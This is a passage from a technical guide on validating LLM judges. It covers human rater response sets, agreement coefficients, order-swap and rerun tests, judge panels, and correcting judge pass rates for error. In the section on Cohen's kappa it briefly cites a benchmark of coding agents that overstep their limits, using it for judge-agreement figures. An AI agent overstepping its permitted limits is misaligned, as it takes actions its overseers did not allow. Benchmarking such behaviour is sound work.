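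Their model separates what a rater considers acceptable from what the rater finally chooses. Each rater has a response set, which contains every label the rater would accept on careful reflection. For a yes-or-no criterion, it can be "met" alone, "not met" alone, or both. Guerdan and colleagues write the forced choices for an item as

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

where *θ* gives the share of raters with each response set, *E* describes slips of attention that make raters report a different set, and *F* gives the chance that a rater with a particular set will pick each label. If a rater accepts both labels, *F* determines which one goes into the data.

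Suppose that, for the "small claims" answer, 20% of people accept only "met", 20% accept only "not met" and 60% accept both. Those who accept both tend to be cautious and choose "met" only one time in ten. If nobody makes a mistake, the share who choose "met" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%.

The team runs two candidate judges many times each. Judge A accepts the labels in exactly the same proportions as people do, but when it accepts both labels, it chooses "met" nine times out of ten. Judge B never treats the answer as borderline.

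| | Would accept "met" | Would accept "not met" | Chooses "met" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Judge A | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Judge B | 26% | 74% | 26% |

On forced choices, judge B matches people perfectly, while judge A usually gives the opposite verdict. But if the team wants to flag only the answers that most people would find unacceptable, judge B is wrong to flag this answer and judge A is right not to. The team can't learn this from forced choices alone, because many different mixtures of response sets produce the same 26%.

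Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent. They asked nine commercial models for both a forced choice and a response set. They chose the best judge by the usual agreement statistics and measured how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs have some property. Judges chosen this way did as much as 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets.

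The models handled borderline cases very differently. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight models, when a model had chosen the negative label for fluency, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge of fluency by one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, the same judge came out best on both a standard statistic and the direct test.

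This evidence is limited because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other label, and they tried a range of values based on measurements from the models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the loss could be under plausible assumptions. Nobody has yet measured the loss with real response sets from people.

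The remedy takes little work. Guerdan and colleagues mainly advise telling raters what to do with borderline cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Agent-ValueBench's rule that doubtful cases get the lower defensible score serves a similar purpose. Where a third option isn't practical, raters can mark every label they would accept. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both a single label and the full set of acceptable labels for only 100 items worked nearly as well as collecting full sets for every item. The tenancy team needs this for plain language but not for deadlines, which are either right or wrong.

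### When the human ratings are poor

A team might reasonably doubt that people are more trustworthy than the judge, and Mei and colleagues give this doubt some support. They read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated long generated texts, and checked whether each paper reported 20 details, such as the instructions to raters and how the researchers recruited them. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of these, but the median paper reported seven.

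About half of the papers described the raters' guidelines. Only 46% reported how well the raters agreed, and 22% described how they ensured the quality of the ratings. The median sample was 170 items and the most common number of raters was three, but no paper used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many items it needed to detect a difference of a given size. Papers that used human ratings to check an LLM judge were not obviously better documented than the rest.

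This evidence covers only what papers report, and a team may train its raters well without mentioning it. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so reporting is probably worse than their counts suggest. But deciding whether a paper reports something isn't always easy. In a trial on five papers, three of the review's annotators matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Still, it's fairly clear that readers often can't tell whether a paper's human ratings are any good.

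Noisy human labels make a judge harder to assess. Suppose the raters and the judge each get about 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts right and make their errors independently. They will agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so their 82% agreement will understate the judge's accuracy. If a confident tone leads both the raters and the judge to pass wrong answers, those shared errors will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

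The flaws in human labels are reasons to collect them more carefully, and a small team can make most of the improvements. When two raters disagree about a legal deadline, they can look up the law and agree on a better label than either first impression. Their original labels should still be kept, because they show how often people disagree and help a reader see whether a judge's 82% agreement with human labels is close to the best anyone could expect.

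Sometimes raters keep disagreeing after they have discussed the rubric and checked the facts. In that case, the criterion has no single right answer for these outputs, and a precise-looking average would be misleading. A team that skips the human check still relies on human judgment, because someone wrote the judge's prompt and decided that the first few scores looked right. That person was a single rater who wasn't blinded, and nobody recorded their labels.

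### Questions the judge can't answer

Human labels are most valuable where the judge lacks the knowledge to grade an answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. The questions came from existing datasets and a new set on business and finance. The researchers also had the judge models answer the questions, so they could compare each judge's grading on questions it got right with its grading on those it got wrong.

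Judges graded much less reliably on questions they couldn't answer, and a good overall agreement rate can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 tenancy questions. If it agrees with people on 95% of those but only 60% of the other 20, its overall agreement is still 88%. The assistants probably also get those 20 questions wrong most often, so the judge is least reliable where the team most needs it to catch errors.

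Part of the link may exist because hard questions are harder for anyone to grade. But giving the judges a correct answer written by a person improved their grading, so missing knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. The quality of the reference answer mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, agreed with people more closely when given good human-written references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

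Current models can answer far more questions than the judges in that study, so judges are now weakest on harder or more local questions, such as those about a deadline that applies in only one place. To find these questions, the tenancy team can have the judge answer a sample of tenants' questions without seeing the legal summary. A housing lawyer can mark those answers, and the team can then label extra assistant answers to the questions the judge got wrong. Even a judge that can answer a question correctly may accept a wrong answer to it.

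If the judge grades less accurately on questions it answered incorrectly itself, the team can have the lawyer write reference answers for those questions or add the missing rules to the legal summary, then test the judge again on new answers.

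## Measuring consistency and agreement

The easiest figure to report after testing a judge against human labels is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and people gave the same label. Raw agreement can be very high even when the judge misses most of the cases the team cares about.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a safety team has 1,000 chatbot transcripts, and people have labelled 50 of them harmful. An LLM judge flags 40 transcripts, 20 of which people had labelled harmful.

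| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Judge: harmless | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and people agree on 20 harmful and 930 harmless transcripts, 950 in total, so raw agreement is 95%. A judge that never flagged anything would get the same score. This judge missed 30 of the 50 harmful transcripts, or 60%, and half of its flags were wrong.

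Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and people applied each label at their actual rates but independently of each other. The judge flags 4% of transcripts and people flag 5%, so by chance both would flag 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% and both would clear 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%. That makes *p*ₑ 91.4%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that never flags anything gets 0.

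A kappa of 0.42 is a better warning than 95% agreement, but readers can't tell from it that the judge missed 60% of the harmful transcripts. The team should also publish the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, because readers can calculate agreement, kappa and the miss rate from them.

Kappa also depends on how common the harmful transcripts are. A judge that catches 90% of harmful transcripts and clears 90% of harmless ones always has a raw agreement of 90%, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the transcripts are harmful and 0.43 if 5% are. Comparing kappas from datasets with different rates of harm therefore doesn't show which judge is better.

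When harmful cases are very rare, kappa can be close to zero or negative even if the judge and human annotators agree on almost every transcript. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that rarely occurred. Suppose people flag one of 100 transcripts and the judge flags a different one. They agree on 98% of the transcripts, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01.

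The paper attributes its negative values largely to the rarity of the violations. That is partly fair, since kappa in this example would be 1 if the judge had flagged the same transcript as people did. But the judge found none of the violations, so a kappa near zero isn't misleading. The team needs more harmful examples before it can tell whether the judge is good at finding them.

Some researchers use other coefficients when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1. AC1's estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label is rare. On the transcripts, the judge gets 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1. The judge that never flags anything gets the same scores, so these coefficients are a poor choice when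 the rare label is the one that matters.

### Which coefficient fits which ratings

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item, using categories with no order. Other designs need other coefficients, and Caban sets out which one to use for each:

| Ratings | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered scores such as 1–5 | Weighted kappa or ordinal Krippendorff's alpha |
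| Two fixed raters, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters, ordered or continuous scores | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal or interval |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of raters per item | Krippendorff's alpha |

In Caban's survey, 11 of the 55 papers used a coefficient that didn't fit their design. Five of those 11 applied unweighted kappa to an ordered scale. Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as equal to one between 1 and 5.

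The difference can be large. Suppose people score 100 tenancy answers from 1 to 5, with 20 answers at each score, and two judges also use each score 20 times. Judge A matches people on 60 answers and is one point off on the other 40. Judge B also matches on 60, but gives 5 to every answer that people scored 1, and 1 to every answer they scored 5. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 for both. Quadratic weighted kappa is

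κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) ÷ (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The difference expected by chance here is 4. Judge A's observed difference is 0.4 and judge B's is 6.4, so judge A gets 0.90 and judge B gets −0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for categories, ordered scores and continuous scores. It also works with missing ratings, such as when three raters each labelled different but overlapping sets of answers.

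The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from random error or differences between raters. It has several versions, and the choice matters when a judge is consistently harsh or lenient.

Suppose people give five answers 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, and the judge gives them 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the consistency version of the ICC are both 1, because they ignore a constant offset. The absolute-agreement version, which Caban recommends, counts the 30-point offset as disagreement and is 0.36. *Metric Match* (2026), a method for choosing which outputs people should label when checking a judge, uses the consistency version. That is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but a judge could score 1 on it while failing answers that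 people passed.

Numerical scores usually need more than one measure of agreement. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports correlations to show whether the judge ranks answers as people do, and the average absolute difference to show whether its scores are offset from theirs. It adds Cohen's kappa for the pass-or-fail decision, since a judge's scores can correlate well with people's even when the two disagree at the pass mark. The tenancy team would need all three if it required a minimum score before launch.

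### Repeat runs and swapped answers

A team can test a judge's consistency without human labels by sending it exactly the same prompts several times and counting how many verdicts change. This is called a repeat-run or test-retest check. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to 0. This reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times each at temperature 0. Alpha across the runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

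Caban objects to using alpha or kappa for repeat runs of one model, because there is no second rater whose chance agreement needs correcting. The figures show which model was steadier, but they don't measure agreement between raters. The share of verdicts that changed between runs is easier to interpret.

An average score can stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge with nothing changed on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models on difficult prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. A team that rewrites its judge prompt and sees 25% of verdicts change needs to compare that figure with an unchanged rerun, or it could easily credit the new wording with an effect that is mostly noise.

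Pairwise judges also need an order-swap test. The team shows the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the verdict is consistent. If it picks the answer shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, the order decided the verdict. When the prompt allows ties, the judge may declare a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, which is worth counting separately from a full reversal.

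*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports this test for four judges, with 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with about 50% expected from random choice.

By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 and concluded that position bias had almost disappeared. Both results could be right, because the judges differ and the order of the answers probably matters most when they are nearly equal and the judge can't declare a tie. The tenancy team should run the test on its own pairs, particularly if its two assistants are close in quality.

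To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. For large tests, they suggested showing each pair once in random order, which halves the number of judgments. Over many pairs, random ordering stops the bias from favouring either assistant, but each verdict may still depend on the order. They also found that adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

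### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran all of these tests together in *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026). They tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. The data came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preference labels), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer was objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer).

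The study measured agreement by running each judge once on every item and comparing its verdicts with the labels. It measured consistency by running 17 of the judges three to five times per item on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with the answers in both orders. It also tested all 21 judges on MT-Bench for position bias and a preference for longer answers. The temperature was always 0. Several models ran with their built-in reasoning turned off or limited, so they might do better in normal use.

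The table shows seven of the judges. The last three columns are for MT-Bench, and GPT-4o wasn't among the judges with published consistency results.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Alpha on reruns | Changed by swapping | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
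| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.057 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | – | – | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |

GPT-4o looks almost as good a judge as Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench is 0.309, compared with 0.875 for Opus. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench agreement, as many have, could end up with one that often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

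Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but had the most position bias. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, yet swapping the order of the answers changed nearly one in five of its verdicts. Repeating the same prompts can't detect position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 on reruns.

However, the published position-bias figures are hard to reconcile with the swap results. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the first answer's share of wins, with each pair shown in both orders. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders for a share *f* of pairs and is consistent on the rest, the first answer wins 50% + *f*/2 of the time. A bias of 0.192 would therefore mean that swapping changed at least 38% of verdicts, but it changed 18.9%. The published biases may be twice what the definition gives. If so,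 neither Qwen 3 8B nor Gemini 2.5 Flash would exceed the paper's threshold of 0.10 for severe bias. The contrast between reruns and swaps would remain, since it doesn't depend on the bias figure.

Order mattered more on harder questions for most judges. Swapping the order changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell to about 2%.

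The results on answer length are less convincing. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, and Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias towards longer answers is now small. But Chen and colleagues found that surface features such as length and formatting predicted about two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge that agrees with people should show some correlation with length even without a bias. A correlation this close to zero may mean that the measure missed something. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* used a different test and found a bias towards longer answers in all five of its 2026 LLM judges.

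### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues found that every judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had raw agreement of 85.1% and a kappa of 0.484. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because the labels are split evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie.

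The arithmetic doesn't support this. With raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.775. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. With two labels, the judge and people would each have to choose the same label about 82% of the time, which is far from an even split.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The labels themselves include ties, and kappa seems to have been worked out on all of them. The 2023 results for GPT-4 and human voters on MT-Bench allow a check, because Zheng and colleagues published agreement both ways:

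| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties included | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

Kappa is 0.49 with ties included and 0.70 without them. Norman and colleagues report a kappa very close to 0.49 for judges with 85% raw agreement, so their kappa almost certainly includes ties. In the 2023 figures, the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49 is 36 points. Including ties accounts for 19 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

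Chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced. Norman and colleagues say the opposite, and use it to explain why the gap between raw agreement and kappa is widest on MT-Bench. JudgeBench and RewardBench have no ties in their human labels, and with two evenly split labels the gap equals the judge's error rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 4.4% of the time on RewardBench, with a gap of 5.9 points, and GPT-4o was wrong 33.3% of the time on JudgeBench, with a gap of 35.8 points. The average gap is small on RewardBench mainly because judges make few mistakes there.

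About half of the MT-Bench gap therefore comes from the missing ties, and the gap doesn't show that the judges are poor. With ties included, two people agreed with each other 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. *Rating Roulette* (2025) similarly found an alpha of 0.478 between MT-Bench's human raters. So a judge with a kappa of 0.48 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can predict their votes, which helps explain why the 21 judges score so similarly on MT-Bench.

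Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that the provider can't return a stored reply.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
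5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks take little work and would catch many bad judges. The first should also include calculating raw agreement and kappa on the same items. The fourth can help the tenancy team choose between models, but it doesn't replace human labels on the team's own answers. Position bias matters just as much when reruns are less stable, so there is no reason to limit the fifth check to very repeatable judges.

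### What averaging adds

If one judge's scores are unreliable, a team can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be:

*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

*R*₁ is the reliability of a single rater and *k* is the number of raters. The formula applies to people as well as models. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) estimates that ratings of relevance had a reliability of 0.453 for one expert and 0.713 for the average of three. Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.84, the square root of 0.713. A judge that correlates with it at 0.75 is therefore only about 0.09 below the maximum.

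Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, applied the same idea to LLM judges. Six models checked answers to 200 medical cases against detailed rubrics, making about 14,500 yes-or-no judgments. The ICC was 0.553 for a single judge's case scores and 0.881 for the average of all six, which matches the formula: 6 × 0.553 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.553) = 0.881.

The increase means that another panel of similar judges would give similar average scores. Those scores may be no closer to a doctor's, because the formula counts everything the judges have in common as reliable, including their shared mistakes.

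The researchers checked only one of the six judges against evidence from outside the panel. A physician labelled 60 cases, chosen because the judges had disagreed on them, and GPT-OSS-120B matched 79.6% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.578. That is decent agreement for hard cases, but it doesn't show how well the six-judge average would have matched the physician.

The panel's reported alpha on individual criteria, 0.999, is probably a mistake. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the imbalance between yes and no labels, but imbalance tends to lower both alpha and kappa. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.439, and with six raters and two categories, alpha should be close to that. One member, Qwen3-4B, had a kappa of only 0.235 with GPT-4.1.

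The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that the raters are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats its projection for five judges as an upper bound because the judges came from different model families. The six medical judges were not interchangeable either, and adding a weak judge could make the panel's average less accurate.

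*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of its nine judges. At that correlation, nine judges carry about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. A high correlation between judges raises the Spearman-Brown figure whatever the cause, but if the cause is shared errors, each extra judge also adds less information.

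Averaging repeat runs of one judge usually adds even less. Nine of the twelve essay graders Sunkavalli tested reached a reliability of 0.80 from a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 made the scores steadier but barely changed how harsh each judge was, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

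*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a more extreme case with two models small enough for researchers to run on their own computers. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using the same detailed rubric. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the models' scores.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
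| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average absolute difference from people | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because the ICC for their average score was 0.996, which is unusually high for open-ended answers. The two judges correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters.

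Both judges are old and small, and a tiny GPT-2 model wrote all the answers, so the study is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. On factual questions, the correlations with people's scores were 0.592 for LLaMA and 0.678 for Qwen, but on mathematics they were 0.026 and 0.506. A team that compared the two judges only by rerunning them would have chosen LLaMA, even though its scores were further from people's overall and almost unrelated to them on mathematics.

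## Turning judge scores into a result that allows for judge error

A team can still get a sound result from a judge that makes mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes each kind. The team can estimate these rates from its human labels, then use them to correct the judge's average score and calculate a margin of error that accounts for the judge's mistakes.

### How judge errors change a pass rate

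Suppose the tenancy team's judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and people's final labels count as the truth. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of an assistant's answers are good, the judge rightly passes θ·Se of all the answers and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The team sees the sum:

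*p* = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 60% of the first assistant's answers are good and 50% of the second's, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on both. The judge will pass 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the first assistant's answers and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of the second's. These pass rates put the assistants in the right order but shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 7.

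The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.7 here. Statisticians call this number Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. This judge also overstates true pass rates below two-thirds and understates those above it, so an assistant with 90% good answers would appear to have 83%.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

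θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first assistant, this is 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 60%, and for the second, 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The correction is unstable when *J* is small, because dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. A 3-point sampling error in the pass rate becomes about 4 points when *J* is 0.7 and 30 points when *J* is 0.1. The formula can also give impossible results. If a judge passes 15% of answers, its estimated specificity is 0.8 and *J* is 0.7, the corrected rate is −7%.

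An impossible result can also come from how the team chose the answers to label. In the earlier example, the judge passed 90% of all answers. People labelled 50 of its passes and 50 of its fails, and agreed with 48 of the passes and 35 of the fails. Counting those labels directly gives a sensitivity of 48/63 = 76%, a specificity of 35/37 = 95% and a corrected pass rate of 120%. The error arises because the judge's fails make up half of the sample but only 10% of all answers. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full set gives a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 66% and a corrected pass rate of 89%.

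### Why one accuracy figure doesn't protect a comparison

Now suppose the second assistant's mistakes are harder to spot, perhaps because its invented deadlines sound plausible, and the judge's specificity on its answers is only 0.6. Its pass rate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. The first assistant is still at 62%, so the worse assistant scores higher. Even with 10,000 answers from each assistant, the usual 95% interval for the second assistant's lead would be 1.7 to 4.3 points.

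The judge's accuracy over both assistants is 80.5%, about the same as the agreement figure that researchers have cited since 2023. Reporting accuracy separately for each assistant, 86% and 75%, would reveal the problem here, but not in every case. If the judge passed all of the second assistant's good answers and failed 72% of its bad ones, it would be 86% accurate on both assistants, and the second would still have the higher pass rate, 64% to 62%.

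What matters is the balance of wrong passes and wrong fails for each assistant:

bias = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se)

If the judge's specificity on the second assistant is 0.6, its scores are biased upward by 2 points for the first assistant and 15 points for the second. This 13-point difference turns the first assistant's true 10-point lead into a measured 3-point deficit.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate, and the whole 95% interval, from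 17.3 to 7.9 points less, was below zero. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since the prompt asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key records only whether the final letter was right. Even so, the raw scores were wrong about which model got more questions right.

A biased judge can produce false findings even when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no true difference between the conditions and counted how often standard significance tests on a biased judge's scores found one. For ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when the judge's quadratic weighted kappa with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect agreement. This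 is probably because such a judge has little random error, so the tests detect even a small bias towards one condition. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa lowered the risk of false findings but didn't remove it.

### Uncertainty from both sets of answers

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to LLM judges and derive an interval for it. They estimate Se and Sp from a labelled set and put the estimates into the formula. The corrected rate is then uncertain for three reasons: the judge scored only *n* test answers, the estimate of Sp comes from only *m*₀ bad answers, and the estimate of Se comes from only *m*₁ good ones. The variance has a term for each:

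Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95% interval is roughly θ ± 1.96√Var(θ). The published version adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts and shifts the centre slightly to make the interval more accurate for small samples.

Suppose people label a random 100 of the first assistant's 500 answers and find 60 good and 40 bad, and only the judge scores the other 400. The three terms are 0.00059, 0.00064 and 0.00054. Dividing their sum by 0.7² gives a variance of 0.0036, so the result is 60% ± 11.8 points. The judge's raw pass rate would be 62% ± 4.8 points, but that interval is narrower only because it treats every verdict as correct. Having the judge score unlimited extra answers would remove the first term, but the margin would still be ±9.6 points.

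Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test answers, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

The variance formula also shows which labels are most useful. The method starts with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers and calculates κ = (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se), the ratio of the judge's two error rates (not the agreement statistic that shares the symbol). Out of a total budget of *m* labels, it then assigns

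*m*₁ = *m* ÷ (1 + (1/*p* − 1)√κ)

to good answers and the rest to bad ones. For the first assistant, κ is 2, and 100 labels divide into 54 good answers and 46 bad ones. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. The difficulty is that nobody knows which answers are good before labelling them. The team could plant errors in good answers to get more bad ones, but the judge might find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones, which would make its specificity look too high.

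### When the labels alone would do better

The team could also ignore the judge and report the share of the 100 labelled answers that people passed. In the example, that gives 60% ± 9.6 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's ± 11.8 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better. With a large labelled set and unlimited answers for the judge to score, it has the smaller variance when

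θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it doesn't help at any true pass rate unless both exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, it helps if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

Seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet this standard on Chatbot Arena comparisons between an old model, Alpaca-13B, and its rivals. The test was hard because the judges had to match individual visitors' votes. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the standard when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Newer judges may do better.

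A correction based on few labels can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a different random 10% of the data as labels. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, and the corrected scores did so 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores reproduced it 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors had little effect on the order, so the correction mostly added noise. When 40% of the data was used as labels, the corrected scores reproduced the ranking 75% of the time and the raw scores 61%.

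### Prediction-powered inference

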